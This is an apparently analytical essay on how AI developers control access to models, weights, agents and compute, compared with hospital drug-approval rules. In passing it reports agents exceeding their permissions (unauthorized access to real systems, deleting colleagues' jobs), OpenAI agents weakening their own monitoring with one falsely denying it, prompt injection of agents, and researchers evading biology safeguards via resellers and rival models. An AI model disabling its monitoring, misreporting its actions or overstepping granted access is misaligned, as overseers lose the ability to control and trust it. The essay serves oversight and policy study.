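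Completion rates and fallback rates measure how freely the models answer. They are like the share of orders a hospital pharmacy fills, which doesn't measure whether patients recovered. In describing their programs, the companies give no figures for how many applicants they refuse, how many legitimate users give up, or how often approved customers misuse their access. Even a low rate of detected misuse might not mean that misuse is rare, because the people running a program may not check in the right places, as happened with fast-acting fentanyl.

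Some Daybreak Red customers already have GPT-6 Cyber, and others are waiting for it. OpenAI could learn more from this release if it chose the order of access at random, as Livorsi and colleagues did with their ten hospitals. It could then compare how many vulnerabilities each group repaired and how often each triggered a misuse warning. If it admits the most experienced teams first, the comparison will mostly show that experienced teams do better.

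## How AI developers control access by their own staff and agents

A customer with the highest level of access to Claude still sends requests to a model on someone else's computers. Some of a developer's own employees can access the weights, use unreleased models, run versions without safeguards, or set large numbers of agents to work on the company's systems. A developer might reasonably restrict each kind of access differently because, for example, it can shut down a misbehaving agent but cannot recall stolen weights.

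Most of what the public knows about these restrictions comes from the developers. Twelve have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most frameworks leave it unclear who has the final say on serious matters such as pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero for the involvement of internal auditors. The scores cover only written commitments. A company may have strict rules that it hasn't published, or may not follow the rules it has published.

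### Model weights

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. The report also describes central logs of security events, which software searches for suspicious activity, and early limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, tight enough limits would make copying them slow and give security staff time to notice a theft.

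Each approval gives one person, team or agent one permission for a stated purpose and period. Montefiore's approval for meropenem similarly names an approver and a number of days. But Anthropic did not disclose who may approve as the second person, how long the permission lasts, or how often approvers refuse. If any teammate can approve, the rule will be much more reliable at stopping a thief who has taken over one account than at stopping an employee who has a bad reason for wanting access.

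Anthropic said its security standard did not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", a group that included anyone who could request temporary access to the systems that process weights. Those are the people who use the two-person procedure, so Anthropic was not claiming that the procedure would stop a determined insider.

Some human and automated accounts have standing access, which lets them use a system without a new request each time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain model weights or customer data, but does not state how many remain.

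OpenAI described a similar arrangement in 2024. More than one person had to approve access to storage that held weights, and the permission expired unless the employee renewed it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends stronger security for weights as a model's capabilities increase.

### Unreleased models

Anthropic has an internal model called Model 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that Anthropic has no plans to release it, and that it had not been through the full set of pre-release tests. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

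Anthropic's staff were therefore using a stronger, less tested model than the public had. Giving staff the model first is partly sensible, even though a model can have wider access inside the company, because people have to use a model to find its faults, and a company can watch its employees more closely than it can watch the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's review process before internal deployment and its monitoring of internal use.

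The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to significant agents used only inside the company. A group of safety advisers reviews the evidence and recommends a decision, which the company's leaders then make. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. These deployments now need a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Each company judges for itself which agents are significant or which deployments are large-scale, so an outsider can't tell from the framework whether a particular model needed a review.

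### Models without safeguards

Researchers need helpful-only versions of a model, because they learn little about what a model could do when it refuses. Developers also rely on contractors, who rate a model's answers or try to provoke bad ones. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors did this work. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

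The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that someone with dangerous aims could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people had sent on these platforms. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 were deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen tests. They found no clear misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

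If Sonnet 5 missed little, this is fairly reassuring about those eleven months, but less so about the controls. Anthropic did not consider these platforms in its February 2026 risk report, and has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also believes that other, similar gaps are now more likely. The exemption covered everyone with access to a platform rather than named people. If each person had needed a separate grant, somebody would probably have noticed that 50,000 had been issued.

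In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The route had been open for several weeks when Anthropic learned of it. Anthropic closed it the same day, and nobody took weights or customer data.

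Even a well-vetted person may be unable to control what a model does. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, although the testers had permission to use the models. The models were running without cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal for such tests, and the outside company's environment they ran in had internet access by mistake.

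Anthropic paused these tests, then asked every organization that runs them to adopt new practices, which it also follows internally. Under these practices, testers should cut off internet access by default and check the isolation before each evaluation. Each prompt should state what the model may and may not touch, and a monitor should stop any run that goes outside those limits. In August, Anthropic was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

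### Agents and computing power

Anthropic's engineers write in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. They now grant such access routinely and consider their developers more productive for it. They also acknowledge that better training and safeguards make a failure less likely but do not reduce the damage it could do.

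In one such failure, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions let the new agents act without asking permission, and the monitoring did not cover them. The agent accidentally deleted other people's computing jobs, and staff shut it down. thezvi points out that nobody caught it doing anything sinister. But Anthropic found the problem only because the agent broke something that people were using, and a less noticeable mistake might have lasted much longer.

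Anthropic runs its most autonomous agents in isolated environments or under classifiers that can block an action, and it uses software to review changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Automated systems also search the records of what agents have done. The August risk report acknowledged that these searches did not cover all employees or all work on the most sensitive computers. Two weeks later, Anthropic said it had extended them to most internal use of its most advanced agents.

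When Anthropic checked the automated exercises it uses to train its models, it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed exercises in use for longer. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to July 21, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected working systems, but METR has not verified this.

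In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

If an agent changes the monitoring and then falsely denies it, the company can restrict the agent without first settling why it did so. Requiring a person's separate approval for changes to the monitoring prevents an agent that misreads a routine instruction from making one on its own. Because an agent may give a reviewer a wrong answer about what it did, the evidence has to come from records that the agent cannot edit.

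Computing power is the least documented of the four kinds of access. Neither Anthropic's 2025 security report nor its August 2026 post mentions a limit on how many agents an employee may run, or special approval for running a very large number. The number matters because a thousand agents might finish in a day a task that would take one agent a year. A developer that approves a task but not the number of agents working on it has no equivalent of Montefiore's rule that a higher dose needs a new approval.

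### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Customer tiers do not apply when a developer uses its own models to build better ones. The best public evidence on how much this matters comes from METR, whose researchers received employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, October 2026). Between August 12 and October 29, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

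METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR mainly used an index that combines many capability tests. The table shows how the result depends on the method.

| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
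| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. As a rough illustration, if Anthropic is now moving at twice its old speed, it would be moving at roughly 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

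Even so, the estimate suggests that much of a strong model's value to its developer comes from internal use. Internal use also carries some of the risk, since a faulty or misused model could affect later models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

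Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

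Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival could use an accurate account of how the company speeds up its research. But the same reason would apply to almost any evidence about internal use, because the best evidence that a model is valuable inside the company is usually a description of what it does there. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier review that relied only on the company's internal risk report, was published without redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed it. The team with much more access learned more but could publish a smaller share of what it learned.

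Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between making models more capable and safer. That check would have been the closest thing to outside evidence on the fourth kind of access. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it admits that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

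According to another of its 2026 risk reports, Anthropic gives the unredacted text to an internal stress-testing team and to technical employees generally, and asks the reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. Anthropic also publishes a policy for employees to report breaches of its safety rules, with protection against retaliation (Anthropic, 2026). The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the risk reports but had not done so for the August report.

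Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review part of that report, with access to staff messages and code. In 24 minutes, the model found that the draft was largely faithful but that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that could have been described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. A reviewer that can read so much so quickly is useful, but the model was assessing the safety of its own family of models, a conflict of interest that it pointed out.

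### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most strictly to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. It has to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. They must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

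The law requires companies to describe their controls but does not prescribe any. A developer whose framework let every researcher use every model could presumably still comply, as long as it explained how it managed the risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company these rules cover. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework, and vague commitments make this harder to settle.

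The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

The code is more specific than SB 53 about access. Its security measures include restricting unreleased weights to the people and software that need access, reviewing those permissions at least every six months, and running background checks on people who could reach the weights. A six-monthly review is looser than a permission that expires automatically, because someone who changes jobs in January might keep access until June. It is less clear how far the Act covers a model that never reaches the European market, such as Model 2.

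### Proposals for stricter rules, and their cost

In a policy proposal from June, Anthropic (2026) called for laws that go further than SB 53. Large developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones they sell. They would also have to name a senior officer responsible for their safety framework, protect their systems against insiders as well as outsiders, and regularly engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic has an interest in laws that match what it already does, but the proposal would also bind its competitors.

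The proposal sets a demanding test for risk reports, which is that a reader should be able to understand most of the reasoning from public information and reach a similar conclusion to someone who has seen everything. METR's assessment would probably fail this test, because Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. However, the proposal lets companies redact trade secrets, so the redactions might have been legal under the rules Anthropic wants.

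In 2025, the AI safety organization Apollo Research proposed that developers combine several partial safeguards on internal use of their models, each aimed at a different way that such use could go wrong. These include tests for models that conceal their aims, and written policies on who may use a model and for what. Governments could offer help with energy supplies and security in return for information about internal models. This might appeal to a company that fears falling behind its rivals, but it would give the government an interest in the company's growth.

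The research group Forethought warned in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that a few leaders with exclusive access to very capable models could use them to seize power, because they would no longer need the cooperation of large numbers of soldiers or officials. It recommended rules on legitimate use that also apply to a company's leaders, and access to powerful capabilities for several independent groups. An approval system that gives the chief executive the final say does not address this risk, because the chief executive would also be the person most able to misuse the models.

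The main objection to all such rules is that they slow research. Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much. In April, it froze changes to its production training exercises for about a month while it rebuilt the underlying software. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which delayed most new product features. After the July incidents, it paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. If METR is right about the company's speed, a month of delay now loses about as much progress as two months would have before.

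One benefit of the delay was that Anthropic found faults in more than 10% of its training exercises during the April freeze and fixed them before using them again. A company can also choose rules that slow work less. Anthropic reported that its stricter checks on sensitive code did not slow its engineers much, partly because Claude helped review routine changes. Anthropic still argues for coordinated limits across the industry, because a developer that slows down alone may fall behind one that doesn't.

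How much an approval rule slows work also depends on the kind of access it covers. Few people need the weights, so requiring a second person's approval delays few projects. Engineers use agents all day, so requiring approval for every task would interrupt nearly everyone. Staff would soon ask for a broad exemption for internal use, like the one that left the contractors' conversations unblocked for eleven months.

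## Whether the comparison holds, premise by premise

Hospitals can run approval rules because of some ordinary facts about drugs, doctors and pharmacists. A proposal to copy those rules for AI assumes that similar facts hold for capabilities, users and developers. The argument has six premises:

1. A developer can separate one capability from another, as a pharmacy separates drugs.
2. A requester's purpose and credentials predict safe use.
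3. The requester is distinct from the thing restricted.
4. The approver is independent of those who gain from approval.
5. Harm happens often enough for the developer to measure it and tune the rules.
6. People who meet a refusal have no easy substitute.

Hospitals don't fully satisfy these premises either. When a specialist refuses one antibiotic, doctors often prescribe another, and the doctor who wants a drug usually supplies the diagnosis that justifies it. The comparison is doubtful only where a premise is much less true of AI than of hospitals.

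### Separating one capability from another

A pharmacy can restrict meropenem without restricting vancomycin, but a model's skill at attacking software is much harder to separate from its skill at repairing it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to exploit software flaws. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. A company that wanted a model to repair flaws but not exploit them would not have known what to leave out of the training.

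Removing a skill after training is also difficult. Developers can try "unlearning", which adjusts the model's weights to suppress a subject. But dangerous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, as *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so the adjustment tends to damage both.

A developer might do better to build the separation in from the start. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method called GRAM, which adds a small module to each layer of a model for every restricted subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared core learns from it only part of the time. After training, the developer can switch the virology module off for some users and leave it on for others. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations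 from one training run.

The researchers compared the result with an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = (training the ordinary model needed to reach the same performance on a subject) ÷ (training it received in total)

A ratio of 1 means the two models perform equally well on the subject. In a test on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep and scored 0.61 on one it was meant to lose. Separate models that never saw the unwanted stories scored 0.96 and 0.65, so switching a module off worked about as well as never teaching the topic. The 0.61 is still well above zero because general skill with language carries over to unfamiliar topics. In tests on scientific text, removal became more effective as the models grew, up to the largest tested, which had 5 billion weights.

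Modules also work better than filtering when labels are imperfect, which matters because nobody can read everything a large model trains on. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but 56% of what it flagged was harmless. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half their data, filtering left the unwanted subjects at 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Shilov and colleagues used a related method to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed the learning of other subjects by 6%, and restoring the biology took about seven times as much retraining as after a standard unlearning method.

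These results make the premise more plausible for broad subjects. But the largest commercial models are much bigger than any in these tests, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant would undo the separation. Their modules also divide knowledge by subject. The method might be able to withhold virology from unapproved users, which is like restricting a class of antibiotics. A restriction by indication would have to allow vaccine design while withholding the design of a more dangerous virus. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate wanted and unwanted skills that overlap that much.

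### Purpose, credentials and five groups of scientists

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

| Research | Apparent purpose | Setting | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
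| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A grant application for work that could also help vaccine research | Apparently civilian researchers, with the work planned at a military institute | Blocked the application, though Claude later helped edit related papers |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Understanding severe disease | A credible institution | Kept the work to two weak models, which helped for weeks |
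| Genes that help poxviruses disable immune defenses | Finding out how to weaken the virus | A state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities | Allowed Opus 5 to draft the whole grant application in about an hour |
| An atlas of animal venoms and software to optimize them | New painkillers and antidepressants | A state-supported program | Mostly did not intervene |
| Redesigning toxins | Mostly medical | A national research program | Mostly did not intervene |

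On paper, these people look like good candidates for access. They were working scientists, most had institutional backing, and each project had a purpose a committee could approve. Anthropic was worried by the combination of the subject, the institution and the effort to hide, but it does not assert that any of them intended harm. In every case, someone had got around the controls that keep out users in unsupported countries, often through resellers.

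Outside experts found the same facts less alarming. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, who said that the germs in these cases occur naturally and already threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A link to a military institute doesn't prove there is a weapons program either, since the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. The disguises might indicate secret work, or scientists in a blocked country who wanted the best tool for their careers. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, also thought the cases were consistent with legitimate research.

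The five cases cannot show how well credentials predict safe use, because nobody outside the projects knows which of them, if any, were unsafe. Anthropic also picked them for being notable. A proper test would compare how often people with and without credentials misuse a model.

The cases do raise a difficulty that hospitals rarely face, which is that applicants may not know what their work is for. A doctor who orders meropenem nearly always knows its purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. They could have applied for access honestly and still given the wrong purpose.

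Skill also affects risk differently in the two systems. A hospital wants an oncologist who has recently treated many patients because experienced doctors make fewer mistakes. Credentials make accidents with an AI model less likely too, but an experienced virologist who deliberately misuses the model's answer can do more harm than a novice with the same answer.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded from these cases that it needs more checks on people. Its classifier was designed to stop novices from obtaining known weapons, so it let the venom and toxin projects through. Because software cannot reliably infer intent from this kind of technical work, the company argues that it can safely offer its strongest biology capabilities only through programs for trusted users, backed by stored records. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra, a researcher at the policy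 institute RAND, makes a similar case for the biological data most useful for weapons. Guerra would give legitimate scientists tiered access to it, partly because closing it to everyone would slow research.

A program for trusted users could examine the information Koblentz said he would want, including the applicant's publications, institution and funding, none of which is available to a classifier that processes a single message. The program would also have excluded all five groups as they operated, because they hid their locations. But this would mainly have been a crude restriction by country. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

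The clearest warning sign in the toxin case was the researcher's instruction to Claude to keep the toxin's identity vague in progress reports. Anthropic could learn of this only from the conversation, not from an application form. Credentials are most useful for making a user traceable, so that someone can act when the records look wrong. On their own, they are weaker evidence of safe use than a prescriber privilege is in a hospital.

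### When an agent makes the request

Unlike a drug, an AI agent can request more access for itself, and its ability to act is part of what the developer wants to restrict. If a reviewer asks why the access is necessary, the agent may also supply the answer.

Agents often take more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an overly powerful tool more than 30% of the time, even though a more limited one would have worked. It adds that approvals rarely depend on what access the agent already has or how often it has asked. An approver who sees ten small requests one at a time may allow all of them, even if they would have refused the same requests together.

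The request may also come from someone else. In what security researchers call the confused-deputy problem, a program with broad permissions uses them on behalf of someone who has few. For example, an agent might read a web page containing hidden instructions and follow them using its owner's permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding whether to authorize each action as it comes up instead of granting broad trust at the start.

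A developer can partly rescue the premise by treating a person as the real requester. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) makes the human user the source of all authority, and assumes that an attacker may control the output of any agent's model. The person passes some permissions to an agent, which may pass some of those to a sub-agent:

sub-agent's permissions ⊆ agent's permissions ⊆ person's permissions

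The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right, so each step can narrow permissions but never widen them. A record of the chain connects every sensitive action to a person. Hospitals do something similar when they let a nurse practitioner continue chemotherapy but not start it.

Limits on quantity need a further rule when one person runs several agents. Suppose a person may use 1,000 hours of computing and starts ten agents, each with the same limit. Even if every agent obeys its limit, together they could use 10,000 hours. Under *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), the agents would draw on one shared total. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests limiting which permissions an agent may pass on, and withdrawing permissions along the whole chain of delegation if an agent behaves suspiciously.

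The person may still approve a request without understanding it, which *Access Control for Agentic AI* does not count as approval. It cites the permission requests of phone apps, which people stopped understanding and, much later, stopped noticing. The agent may also interfere with the system that enforces the rules. *Delegation Without Trust* assumes that this system is secure, but OpenAI could not have relied on that when its agents weakened their own monitoring.

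### Who gains from an approval

Hospital approvers are not wholly independent, since the hospital pays them and often saves money when they refuse a drug. But the doctor who wants the drug presses for approval, and at UCSF Health a doctor who advocates for a drug leaves the room before the committee votes.

An AI developer has fewer reasons to refuse. It earns money when it approves a customer and may speed up its research when it approves its own staff. It also writes the criteria, judges the applications and decides which results to publish. Gounder notes that no US law required Anthropic to build the classifier that caught the chikungunya request, or to tell anyone about it. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company with doing both, but warned that such efforts are voluntary. A developer that fell behind a rival could loosen its rules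 without anyone else's approval.

The developer would also suffer if an approved customer caused a disaster. Anthropic's forced withdrawal of two models in June 2026, for example, must have been expensive. The developer therefore has good reason to refuse an obviously dangerous applicant, but much less reason to worry about harm that nobody could trace back to the model.

Developers can also allow outside review. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, the reviewers saw five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review. They also received answers to more than two dozen questions. This was real scrutiny, but it came after the company had made its decisions and dealt with its overall risk. METR did not decide who received access and could not have stopped a particular grant, whereas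 the pharmacist at Montefiore can withhold meropenem.

### Counting the harm

Regulators could relax clozapine's testing schedule because a patient registry had recorded how the risk fell over time. AI developers have no comparable data on catastrophic misuse. Engineered pandemics would be too rare to study this way, and developers cannot wait for several to occur before adjusting their rules.

Developers have good data on the inconvenience of restrictions, such as the false alarms that led Anthropic to loosen Fable 5's biology safeguards. A prevented attack generates no complaints and often leaves no record. A company that adjusts its rules based on what it can count will therefore tend to loosen them, whether or not that is wise.

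Cybersecurity is different because the harm is common. Anthropic describes criminals who broke into a software company, then used Claude and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Investigators can count the victims of such attacks and work out which safeguards failed. They have more difficulty judging how much the model contributed, because the criminals might have managed a slower attack without it.

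For rarer dangers, a developer can count near misses. It can plant dangerous requests among real ones and see how many its classifier catches, or search stored conversations as Anthropic did for its 30-day sweep. Both methods are useful, but neither measures how often an attempt would have led to real harm. A lack of detected misuse is also hard to interpret. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos models. The safeguards may have worked, attackers may have preferred models that were easier to use, or the investigators may have missed some cases.

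### Open models and rivals

A hospital controls most of the drugs its patients can get, but an AI developer controls only its own models. The operators of the platform in the chikungunya case took advantage of this. If Claude would refuse a question, they sent it to a competitor's more permissive model, and they tested the system to make sure such questions never reached Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operators were back within days.

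Users can also download capable models and run them without supervision. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. The evidence suggests that these open-weight models are several months behind the best restricted ones at cyberattacks:

- AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.
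- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places the same model where the best closed models stood 6 to 7 months earlier, on an index from the research organization Epoch AI.
- AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Moonshot AI's model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to its partners in June, and Moonshot published its model's weights in November.

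AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and its latest results suggest the gap has broadly held since. Some rivals also narrow it by training on Claude's answers, which does not carry over Claude's safeguards. Since February, Anthropic has disrupted such campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. The company's research suggests that a model trained this way can pick up dangerous skills even when the answers contain little about dangerous subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over.

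Restriction still helps, because a worse substitute limits what someone can do. Anthropic thinks the bird-flu researcher got mostly clerical help, because the classifiers blocked the work on its better models. Delay has some value too, depending on what defenders can do in the meantime. A software company can fix a flaw in five months, after which a model that finds it is of little use to an attacker, but five months is not long for developing a vaccine.

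### A rule for choosing between approval and review

Whether these weaknesses matter depends partly on what the restriction costs. A simple rule compares approval before use with review afterwards. Let *p* be the share of requests that are illegitimate and *H* the average harm of each one if nobody intervenes. Prior approval prevents a share *d* of that harm, and later review prevents a share *a*. Prior approval also costs each legitimate requester an amount *c*, in delay and wrongful refusals. The expected losses per request are:

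- with prior approval: *pH*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*c*
- with later review: *pH*(1 − *a*)

Prior approval is better when its loss is smaller, which simplifies to:

*pH*(*d* − *a*) > (1 − *p*)*c*

The rule leaves out reviewers' wages, which an organization could add to the appropriate side. All the dollar values that follow are invented.

For a common antibiotic, suppose *p* is 0.3, *H* is $200 and *d* − *a* is 0.1. The left side is 0.3 × $200 × 0.1 = $6, and the right side is 0.7*c*, so approval is worthwhile only if it costs a legitimate requester less than $8.57. Doctors in Oklahoma City estimated that a restricted prescription took five to eight extra minutes. At $2 a minute, that would cost $10 to $16, so the hospital should choose later review.

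For a rare catastrophic misuse, suppose that only one request in 100,000 is illegitimate (*p* = 0.00001), *H* is $1 billion and *d* − *a* is 0.5. The left side is now $5,000, so prior approval is better even if it costs every legitimate user nearly that much.

The second answer is much less certain than the first. The table shows the highest cost at which prior approval is still worthwhile, for lower and higher guesses of *p* and *H*.

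| Case | *p* | *H* | Highest worthwhile *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, low guess | 0.2 | $100 | $2.50 |
| Antibiotic, middle guess | 0.3 | $200 | $8.57 |
| Antibiotic, high guess | 0.4 | $400 | $26.67 |
| Catastrophe, low guess | 0.000001 | $100 million | $50 |
| Catastrophe, middle guess | 0.00001 | $1 billion | $5,000 |
| Catastrophe, high guess | 0.0001 | $10 billion | $500,000 |

The antibiotic guesses for *p* are realistic, since pharmacists in the North Carolina trial judged 20% of prescriptions inappropriate at one check and 41% at the other. A hospital can get a better figure by auditing a hundred orders. The highest worthwhile cost varies about elevenfold across the antibiotic rows and ten-thousandfold across the catastrophe rows, and more data would do little to narrow the catastrophe range.

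As a rule of thumb, if a search of *n* independent cases finds no misuse, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Anthropic's search of its contractor platforms found no clear misuse among about 50,000 people. Even if the search missed nothing, the share of dangerous people could have been as high as 3 ÷ 50,000 = 0.00006, six times the middle guess of 0.00001. A developer would need to find no misuse among about 300,000 people to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below that guess. *H* is even harder to estimate. Most attempts at a biological weapon would presumably fail, so the average depends almost entirely on how often an attempt succeeds and how much harm a successful one does.

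One criminal group that Anthropic investigated went from first access to bulk data theft in only hours. A reviewer who reads the records the next morning would prevent little of that harm, so *a* is small. A laboratory project takes months, so later review has a better chance of stopping it, unless the user opens another account. Both methods prevent less harm when people can switch to another model. If 80% of the people stopped by either method could do equal harm that way, *d* − *a* would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and the $5,000 would become $1,000.

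Developers have the most control over *c*. Anthropic reported in June that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If each trigger cost a legitimate user $20 of time, the average would be at most $1 a session. The $5,000 is an amount per user, so if each user has 200 sessions, the highest worthwhile cost is $25 a session on the middle guess, and the classifier passes easily. On the low guess it is 25 cents, and the classifier could fail. A manual review that delayed a team of five for two weeks, at $2,000 per person per week, would cost $20,000 and fail even on the middle guess. Fast automatic checks are therefore easier to justify than slow human ones, if they catch nearly as much.

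### Employees compared with customers

Four of the six premises hold better inside a company. A developer can't easily separate the skills in a model's weights, but it can restrict access separately to the weights, an unreleased model, a software tool or a group of computers. It also knows more about its employees than about its customers, and can check a stated purpose against an employee's assigned project. This advantage is smaller for contractors hired by an outside firm. An employee who is refused an unreleased model can't get it from an outside supplier. Minor accidents with agents are probably frequent enough to study, and the company keeps the records and hears from the colleagues whose work was lost. Catastrophes, however, are as hard to count inside a company as elsewhere.

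The premise that the requester is distinct from the thing restricted holds less well inside a developer, because agents do so much of the work there. The approver is also less independent, since they may share a manager and a deadline with the researcher who applies, whereas a customer who applies is at least a stranger to the company.

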